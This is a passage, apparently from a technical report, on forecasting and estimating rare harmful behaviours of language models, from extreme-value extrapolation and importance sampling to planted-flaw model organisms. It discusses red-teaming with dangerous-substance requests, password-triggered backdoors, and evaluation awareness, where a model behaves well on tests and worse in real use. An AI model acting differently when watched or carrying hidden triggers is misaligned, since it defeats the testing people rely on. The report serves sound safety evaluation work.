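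### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the behaviour being studied. A test with no failures can still contain prompts with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in ten thousand, and the highest of these probabilities indicate what a larger set of prompts would contain.

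The method has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ prompts from the source that the model will face in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each one.
3. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

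The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues assume for the scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts that score above $\psi$ falls roughly exponentially as $\psi$ rises. Its logarithm is then a line with a negative slope $a$, and setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

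$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

Because of the double logarithm in the score, the forecast probability can never exceed 1.

For a rough example with two points instead of ten, suppose the top 1% of a sample of 1,000 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, when the prompts become ten times rarer. If the line continues, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

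The forecasts can also be combined into an aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The probability that at least one prompt elicits a failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, that probability is 63%.

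Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the evaluation sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment sets. They tested versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence, because computing a model's probability for a known sentence takes a single pass. The method fits a line to the highest ten scores; for comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

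| Quantity forecast | Mean error, line through the ten highest | Mean error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so the average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These forecasts can show that a risk is growing with use, but they are too rough to certify that a rate is below a set limit.

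Part of the error is unavoidable because the worst prompt in a deployment depends on chance. One prompt in $n$ exceeds $Q_p(n)$ on average, so the probability that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds it is $1-(1-1/n)^n \approx 0.63$. Even a forecast of exactly $Q_p(n)$ would therefore be too low in about 63% of deployments. The actual forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction.

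Harmful answers can take many forms, so fixed sentences are a poor substitute for them. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. However, this took at least a million replies per substance, and plain sampling can still miss rare failures on individual prompts. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no failure in 100 replies.

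The method assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the tail that contains the dangerous prompts. If they don't, the points may curve away from the line, or forecasts may change a lot when the tester leaves out part of the sample. The tester can also check the assumption by fitting the line on 100 prompts and forecasting the worst of the remaining 900. None of these checks would reveal a separate cause of failure that produces no near misses. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, the scores of prompts without the password contain no information about that failure. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, so longer extrapolation is untested, and their forecasts overestimated more the further ahead they reached.

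### Sampling where failures are likely

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model writes one particular token, which stands in for a harmful output, when given random inputs from a known source. The model always writes its most probable next token, so the input alone determines whether the failure occurs.

One approach is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different source $q$ that produces many failures, then corrects for this with the same weights $p(x)/q(x)$ as for distribution shift, where $p(x)$ is again the probability of input $x$ in use. If $F(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

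$$r = \mathbb{E}_{p}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right].$$

Suppose one message in a million contains a certain word, and a model fails only on some of those messages. The tester draws 1,000 messages from a source that matches the original except that half of its messages contain the word. Each message with the word has a weight of $0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002$. If the model fails on 300 of the 1,000, the estimated failure rate is $0.3\times0.000002 = 6\times10^{-7}$. Plain sampling would need about 1.7 million messages on average to find one failure.

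In practice, the tester doesn't know in advance which word matters. Wu and Hilton used two methods to find a suitable source of inputs. One computes which tokens at each position push the model towards the target output and makes those tokens more likely. The other takes a random walk from a starting input, changing it slightly at each step and favouring inputs that bring the model closer to producing the target.

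The method requires $q(x)>0$ for every input that causes a failure and could occur in use. If a second rare word also causes failures and $q$ never produces it, the estimate is too low. A source that produces it very seldom is almost as bad, because most samples miss it and the occasional one that doesn't has an enormous weight. Testers can detect this second problem by computing the effective number of failures,

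$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of failure $i$. For 300 failures with equal weights it is 300. If one of them weighs as much as the other 299 together, it is about 4, and the estimate is little better than a count of four failures. But a cause that the search missed entirely leaves no trace in the weights.

Importance sampling also requires the exact probability that each input occurs in use, which nobody knows for real messages. A tester could have a language model write the inputs, since it assigns a probability to every text, but the estimate would apply to that model's texts and only approximately to what users send.

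### Estimating from activations

Wu and Hilton also estimated failure rates from activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Their best-known method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), starts with the activations from ordinary inputs, rescaled so their components are uncorrelated. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target output and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, and the tester counts how many would produce the target output.

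This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose one part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other is 1 when the first is 0 and 0 otherwise. The two are uncorrelated, yet they are never both 1. If a failure requires both to be 1, the true rate is zero, but recombination gives $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac19$.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation from activations, and that both were more accurate than plain sampling. But before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment, on outputs with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For the rarest outputs, the importance samplers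 often found no input that produced the output, and so returned an estimate of zero. QLD never did this, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs, as expected when its independence assumption fails.

Parulekar and Liu propose another method, which adapts a technique called multilevel splitting. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, and draw many activations from it.
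2. Score each one by how close it comes to producing the target.
3. Discard the low scorers, replace them with copies of the high scorers, and move the copies at random without letting them fall below the new threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the point where the model produces the target.
5. Multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If 10% of samples survive each round, nine rounds are enough to estimate a rate of $10^{-9}$. The estimate depends on the fitted distribution, and the procedure may reach activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

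Which method is better depends on the cost of an error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat r$ of a true rate $r$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1,$$

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. On that measure, QLD beats splitting because it rarely underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both directions about equally, splitting won for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. A tester deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release would probably prefer QLD's bias, while one choosing which of many possible faults to investigate might not.

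All of these results come from transformers with one to four layers, given inputs whose tokens were drawn independently. The reference rates are also noisy because they come from about 4.3 billion samples, in which an output with a rate of $10^{-9}$ appears about four times, for a standard error of 48%. The estimators' errors varied between target tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so a good average score doesn't make the estimate for a particular output reliable.

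Importance sampling has since moved closer to real use. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful reply by altering the model's activations to make it misbehave more often, then reweighting the replies. This takes far fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model, and could supply the elicitation probabilities that tail extrapolation needs.

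### Calculating a rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, explains in *Competing with sampling* that it made outperforming random sampling its main goal in 2025. Its researchers' paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the means and correlations of the activations, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

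One test of rare events used a network with four hidden layers of 256 units. The event was a unit in the last hidden layer exceeding a threshold. The calculation took about as much compute as 5,695 samples. Counting how often an event occurs in that many samples has a larger typical error than guessing zero if the event is rarer than about one in 5,700. The calculation had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about one in 570,000), and still beat the alternatives for events nearly 10,000 times rarer.

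The networks had random weights, however, and the inputs followed a normal distribution. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for, so its accuracy guarantee doesn't apply to trained networks. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. A tester can check these assumptions by comparing the method's estimates with observed rates for events common enough to count, but agreement at one in a thousand doesn't guarantee agreement at one in a billion.

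Wu and colleagues think that a method for trained networks will probably need a record of the training run. They conjecture that, with such a record, a calculation could match any estimate obtained by sampling. This conjecture, which they call bold, would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. User messages pose a separate difficulty, because no formula describes their distribution.

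### Disagreement between separately trained models

Sometimes the obstacle is the cost of checking answers. A developer may have ten million unlabelled inputs but only enough money to have people grade a thousand. The developer can still compare two models' answers, which needs no grading. The idea goes back at least to 2004, when *Co-validation*, a paper cited in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), used disagreement on unlabelled data to validate classifiers.

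*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that two classifiers, each with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, can disagree on anywhere from 0 to $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs. They never disagree if they make identical mistakes, and they disagree on $2\varepsilon$ if their mistakes never overlap. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. Like the lower bounds from consistency checks, this one requires no assumptions.

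*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang et al., 2021) found that two networks trained on the same data, with different random choices during training, disagreed with each other nearly as often as they disagreed with the correct labels. Their rate of disagreement could therefore be used to estimate their error rate.

They attribute this match between disagreement and error to calibration. Suppose that for each photograph in a group, 80% of training runs produce a model that answers "cat" and 20% produce one that answers "dog". Two models picked at random disagree on $1-(0.8^2+0.2^2)=32\%$ of these photographs. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of the photographs show cats and 20% show dogs. A model picked at random is then wrong on $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=32\%$ of them, which equals the disagreement rate.

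Now suppose that on photographs from a new source, the votes still split 80 to 20 but only half of the animals are cats. Disagreement is still 32%, but the error rate has risen to 50%. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a tester most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on the new source requires labels, so the method can fail without any sign in the unlabelled data.

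*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a version with a partial check. For many shifts in the data, plotting many models' accuracy on the original source against their accuracy on the new one gives a straight line. When it does, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree also form a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line. If one pair agrees on 90% of the original inputs and 70% of the new ones, and another pair on 80% and 55%, the slope is 1.5. A model with 88% accuracy on the original source should then have about $70-1.5\times(90-88)=67\%$ on the new one.

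If the agreement rates of many pairs don't form a line, the tester knows not to use the method. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern always holds, and even when agreement rates do form a line, that is only indirect evidence that accuracies do too. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the approach to large pretrained models. The approach is harder to apply to these models because copies fine-tuned from the same one share most of their training and may share its mistakes.

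The 2025 results of Tan and colleagues, described earlier, suggest choosing a second model from another developer, because comparing the two models would expose many errors that repeated sampling misses. How much the comparison reveals probably depends on the behaviour, since the models Blandfort and Pawar tested in 2026 were much more alike in some behaviours than in others.

Comparing two models makes large samples practical because people only have to grade the inputs on which the models disagree. If the models disagree once in 100,000 inputs, a sample of ten million contains about 100 disagreements, which people can grade by hand. The sample size still limits how low a rate can be measured. If two models never disagree on $n$ inputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on their rate of disagreement, but no bound on the rate of failures they share.

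### When the source of inputs changes

Each of these estimates applies to one source of inputs. Suppose a model fails on a single kind of prompt that makes up one message in ten million, and someone posts the prompt on a popular forum. If that prompt then makes up one message in a thousand, the failure rate is 10,000 times higher, although the model hasn't changed and the original estimate was correct. Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same source, and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The search by a trained opponent described earlier is better suited to that case.

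The work needed for a new estimate depends on the method. With importance sampling, a tester who kept the inputs and results can put the new probabilities $p(x)$ into the same formula without running the model again, if the original search covered the inputs that are now common. Disagreement estimates need new unlabelled inputs, and agreement-on-the-line needs a newly fitted line. Tail extrapolation needs new prompts and new elicitation probabilities.

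Jones and colleagues suggest doing this continuously while people use the model. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability among recent messages and refit the line as more arrive, to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would detect a gradual change in what users send, but a prompt that spreads within hours could cause many failures before the next forecast.

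## Testing whether a measure adds anything to the loss

Developers get the loss without extra work, while training an opponent or checking thousands of linked answers takes time and computation. A measure is worth that effort only if adding it to the loss predicts failure on unseen inputs better than the loss alone. Correlation with failure isn't enough, because weak models tend to do badly on everything. For example, the consistency of forecasts correlated with their accuracy, but so did scores on an ordinary exam.

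### Comparing models with equal loss

The cleanest test removes differences in loss from the start:

1. Train many models with one recipe, varying only things that barely affect the loss, such as the random seed (the number that fixes a model's starting parameters, the order of its training data, or both).
2. Keep the models whose held-out losses fall within a narrow band chosen in advance.
3. Score each model with the measure.
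4. Run each model on a separate set of unseen inputs and record its failure rate.
5. Test whether the scores predict the failure rates.

The inputs in step 4 have to stay secret from whoever designs the measure, who might otherwise adjust it to fit them. They also have to differ from the inputs in step 3, because a few badly worded questions in a shared set could raise both the score and the failure rate.

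The usual statistic for step 5 is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order of the models on two lists, so it doesn't require a straight-line relation. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two lists. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose six models have almost the same loss, and a tester wants to know whether each model's rate of contradictions predicts its failures.

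| Model | Held-out loss | Contradictions | Failures per 1,000 secret inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.001 | 4% | 12 |
| B | 2.002 | 9% | 25 |
| C | 2.003 | 2% | 8 |
| D | 2.004 | 7% | 31 |
| E | 2.005 | 3% | 15 |
| F | 2.006 | 8% | 19 |

For contradictions and failures the squared rank differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1-48/210 = 0.77$. For loss and failures they add up to 26, which gives 0.26. Loss and contradictions are almost unrelated, at 0.03. The partial correlation between the measure $m$ and failures $y$, with the effect of the loss $l$ removed, is

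$$\rho_{my\cdot l} = \frac{\rho_{my}-\rho_{ml}\,\rho_{ly}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ml}^2)(1-\rho_{ly}^2)}} \approx 0.79 .$$

The loss alone explains $0.26^2\approx7\%$ of the variation in failure ranks. Adding the measure raises this to $0.07+0.93\times0.79^2\approx65\%$.

That looks impressive, but 37 of the 720 possible orders of six models would match the failures at least as well as the contradictions do. Adding any second predictor also improves the fit to the models used for fitting, even if the predictor is pure noise. A tester should therefore fit one formula with the loss and another with the loss and the measure, then compare their average squared errors on models that neither formula has used:

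$$\text{gain} = 1-\frac{E_{\text{loss + measure}}}{E_{\text{loss}}}.$$

If the error falls from 40 to 25, the gain is 37.5%. A useless measure will often produce a negative gain. For unrelated lists, the standard error of $\rho$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so with 50 models a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be chance.

Noise in the failure rates limits how closely any measure can correlate with them. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared models that differed only in their seeds. It scored each model on two test sets by how often a proof guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter the answer. For models that read handwritten digits, the seeds ranked similarly on both sets, with correlations of at least 0.966. For models trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. If both sets are equally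 noisy samples of the same thing, even a perfect measure could correlate with either of them at only $\sqrt{0.311}\approx0.56$. Testers can find this limit before building a measure by splitting the secret set in half and comparing the rankings from each half.

### Underspecification

Comparing models with equal loss is useful only if they fail differently. They often do, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard explanation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data.

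They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. If each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day and stays infectious for $D$ days, early infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$. Early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% in the first case and about 5% in the second. Which forecast a training run produces depends on its initial parameter values.

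D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on corrupted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
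| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images didn't detectably predict which copies would do well on any of the corruptions. The differences on ObjectNet are small but unlikely to be luck, since a spread that large would occur about 0.2% of the time if errors fell at random among the copies.

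The same thing happened in models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. A hundred versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, had similar accuracy. But the correlation between each version's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

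D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from flaws that the training data cause in every model. The blood test that learned to recognise students has such a flaw, since any seed would produce it. An equal-loss test can't show whether a measure detects this kind of flaw, because all the models share it and so don't differ in the failures the measure should predict. A tester would need to compare them with models trained on better data.

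Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found related differences among models trained to fill in missing words. They used artificial texts whose true word probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss and could train several models almost to it. Accuracy on later classification tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The more accurate models were in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters raise it less. The experiment shows that models with equal loss can differ in how useful they are for a new task, but it provides little evidence about unseen inputs because most of the tasks used text from the training source.

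### Seeds and training choices since 2025

The clearest recent example is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained 270 small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is valid. On the training data, a model could succeed by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match or that every bracket closes properly. The two rules disagree on the string "())(", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

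All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different answers, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 classified these strings by their first bracket alone, though they didn't use that rule on the training data, where it would fail. Changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data often shifted accuracy on these strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

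The training data can also determine which rule a model learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), some models trained with a small vocabulary did well on familiar prompts but failed when the test reversed associations between words and roles that had held throughout training. Models trained with a larger vocabulary passed both tests.

Language models trained on ordinary text are more alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing set of models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and reported highly consistent training apart from a few outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the word probabilities of the largest of these models. The two that differed most from the rest were the ones whose loss had jumped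 during training, so the loss helped to identify outliers.

But models trained with different seeds agree less on some inputs than on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. Models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and unseen inputs are more likely to involve rare material. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained one small model with five seeds. The model's loss on web text had a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, compared with 0.17 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

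Fine-tuning adds further variation. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds varied somewhat more in their cognitive biases than in their scores on a general exam. Averaging over seeds made the results more stable. The average is useful for comparing two datasets, but it may not describe the particular model people will use. How far generalisation depends on random starting parameters is still among AISI's research questions, and few developers could afford to train a leading model 50 times to find out.

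### When ordinary accuracy is enough

Agreement-on-the-line relies on a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line, in which models' accuracy on the original source predicts their accuracy on a new one. This pattern and the ResNet-50 results are consistent, despite seeming to conflict, because they come from comparing different collections of models.

Suppose accuracy on the new source rises by $b$ points for each point on the original source, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If accuracy on the original source has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correlation is

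$$r=\frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

With $b=1.5$ and $\tau=2.4$ points, $r$ is 0.99 for a collection of weak and strong models with $\sigma=10$, but 0.06 for copies of one model trained with different seeds, with $\sigma=0.1$. The line and the scatter are the same in both cases. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between an old model and a much better new one, but nearly useless for choosing among seeds.

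The relation between held-out loss and performance on unfamiliar data can also be weak among models of very different quality. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 small networks for tasks in biology and compared their ranking by held-out loss with their ranking on data from a different source. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules, 0.19 for predicting the response of cells to unfamiliar drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks.

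In one of the protein tasks, every variant in the new data was fitter than the fittest one in training, so the networks had to extrapolate. The networks that extrapolated best were about four times as wide as those chosen by held-out loss and had been trained with about twice the learning rate. Harder inputs alone would have lowered every network's score without changing which was best.

A lower loss can also go with worse behaviour, as it usually did in the emergent-misalignment experiments. A formula fitted to the loss can still predict behaviour in that case, but a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss would choose the worse one.

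### Measures that have faced the test

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule inside their bracket models, using only familiar strings. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each token influences later computations. Some heads distinguished positions where the nesting had gone wrong from other positions. They used the presence of such a head to predict which models would follow the nesting rule on new strings, and compared this with predictions from other attention statistics and from the training settings alone. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a model that follows the rule above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance.

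| Predictor | Models picked at random | Models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models picked at random, the number of layers and the other settings predicted behaviour better than the internal measures did. The internal measures were more useful only when the settings were new, which is the harder and more realistic case. Li and colleagues didn't compare the measures with the exact loss, which may still have varied among models with over 99% accuracy. They also found that disabling one type of head made models follow the nesting rule more often, so a measure can predict a behaviour without detecting its cause.

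A second experiment used the question rules from the start of this report. Its 79 models differed essentially only in their seeds, and all had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. A head that focused on the main auxiliary verb predicted the main-clause rule with a score of 0.76. The experiment is close to the ideal design, but the researchers had to define a new kind of head for the new task.

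Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether measures help someone choose a model. They trained many image classifiers, kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, and let each measure pick one from each of 26 groups. The goal was the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted or altered images. They scored each choice by normalised regret,

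$$\frac{y_{\text{chosen}}-y_{\text{best}}}{y_{\text{worst}}-y_{\text{best}}},$$

where $y$ is the drop in accuracy. The best choice scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

| Basis for choosing | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, best version | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
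| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |
| Held-out loss | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 |

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, did slightly better than held-out accuracy or training loss, but the intervals overlap widely. Training loss beat a random choice even after the researchers limited it to a narrow range. Calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy, had a regret of 0.206. Its regret rose to 0.307 after they removed the part that loss and error rate already explained, so most of its value came from information the developer already had. The researchers had not fixed the limit on training loss in advance, and that comparison reversed when they dropped it. A small drop in accuracy also isn't the same as high accuracy, because a model that does badly on all inputs can show a small drop too.

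Nagarsekar and colleagues show how a measure can predict the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new data, yet still pick the wrong model. Loss on new data is the training loss plus this gap. Suppose one model has a training loss of 1.0 and a gap of 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. A perfect measure of the gap would rank the first model higher, but the second has the lower loss on new data, 1.0 against 1.2. In their experiments, combining held-out loss with a measure based on the size of a network's activations improved the choice of model in three of the four main comparisons and worsened it in the fourth, the task where held-out loss had ranked models worst. One of the improvements came from picking networks that gave nearly the same answer to every input. After the researchers removed such networks, only one improvement remained statistically clear.

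Flatter networks did better in the fill-in-the-word experiments and, to some extent, on corrupted photographs. But in the protein task that required extrapolation, sharper networks of the same architecture did better. A measure validated on one kind of unseen input may therefore not work on another.

A measure can add to the loss by detecting a harm that the loss doesn't cover. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) studied image generators whose held-out loss was still falling while their images became unusually close to particular training images. They detected this by training two copies of a network on separate datasets and comparing the copies' images with each other and with the training data. A developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss could release a model that reveals private photographs.

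A measure also has to improve the choice by enough to matter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained small classifiers that read a language model's activations, using 100 seeds for each design. Picking the seed with the lowest held-out loss instead of a middling one reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 in the median case. The seed that did best on the test was often much better than the one picked, so a better measure might improve the choice further, though part of that seed's lead was probably luck.

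### Flaws planted on purpose

Training with different random seeds may not produce any models with the kind of flaw that matters to the tester. The tester can instead train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, such as inserting security holes when a certain phrase appears. The tester also trains models without the flaw, matches the two groups on loss, and has someone who doesn't know which models are flawed apply the measure. The results give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

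As with rare failures, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when few models have the flaw. If a measure flags 90% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones, and one model in 100 has the flaw, only about 15% of flagged models are flawed. Such a measure is better for deciding which models to examine further than which to reject.

The main doubt about model organisms is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. A developer usually plants a flaw by briefly fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and the measure may detect traces of that fine-tuning instead of the flaw. Testers can partly check this by fine-tuning the models without the flaw for just as long on harmless examples. But they can't rule out that a flaw acquired gradually over a long training run would look different inside the model and lead the model to answer questions about itself differently.

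Some experiments come closer to natural flaws. The researchers trained the bracket models only on correct answers but left the data ambiguous, so the models settled on a rule by themselves. The researchers still knew exactly which inputs would reveal that rule. Emergent misalignment is another intermediate case, because the harmful answers spread well beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. A measure that has detected only planted flaws has much weaker support than one that also detects flaws from ambiguous data and the odd behaviours that automated investigations find in ordinary models. Failing to detect planted flaws is also informative, provided the organisms really do misbehave, because the tester knows there was something to find.

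### When the model recognises the test

Keeping the test set secret prevents developers from training on it, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This is called evaluation awareness. The deployment simulations showed that GPT-5.2 could easily tell conventional tests from real conversations.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model labels 99% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, which is about what GPT-5.2 did. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. A conventional test would then measure

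$$0.99\times0.2\%+0.01\times2\%\approx0.22\%,$$

while the rate in use would be

$$0.054\times0.2\%+0.946\times2\%\approx1.9\%,$$

almost nine times as high. In the worst case that AISI describes, a model is indistinguishable from a well-behaved one during training and pursues harmful goals only after release.

Evaluation awareness can also make a useless measure look valid. If both the measure and the secret set consist of obvious tests, models that recognise them will score well on both, so the two scores will correlate across models even if neither predicts how the models behave in use.

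The simplest check is to mix the test transcripts with real ones and have the model classify them, as in the GPT-5.2 experiment. If it can't tell them apart, recognition is unlikely to explain the results. If it can, the tester still doesn't know whether recognition affects behaviour, because a model may label a transcript correctly when asked but not use that information otherwise. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested catches some cases of recognition, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

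A stronger check changes only the cues that a request is a test. The tester takes a request with an obviously artificial company name and a conveniently visible password, writes a second version with realistic details, and compares the failure rates. Both versions must be equally difficult, or the comparison will also measure difficulty. Testers with access to a model's activations can also try to suppress any internal signal that accompanies recognition of a test and see whether misbehaviour increases. Altering activations can disrupt other behaviour too, so they need to compare the results with those from changes of the same size in random directions.

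The most direct check, which the deployment simulations included, is to compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the rate in actual use. This requires access to usage records, and the misbehaviour has to be common enough to count. If a failure has never occurred in use, the tester has to rely on the other checks.

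## Retesting after the model has been trained on the test

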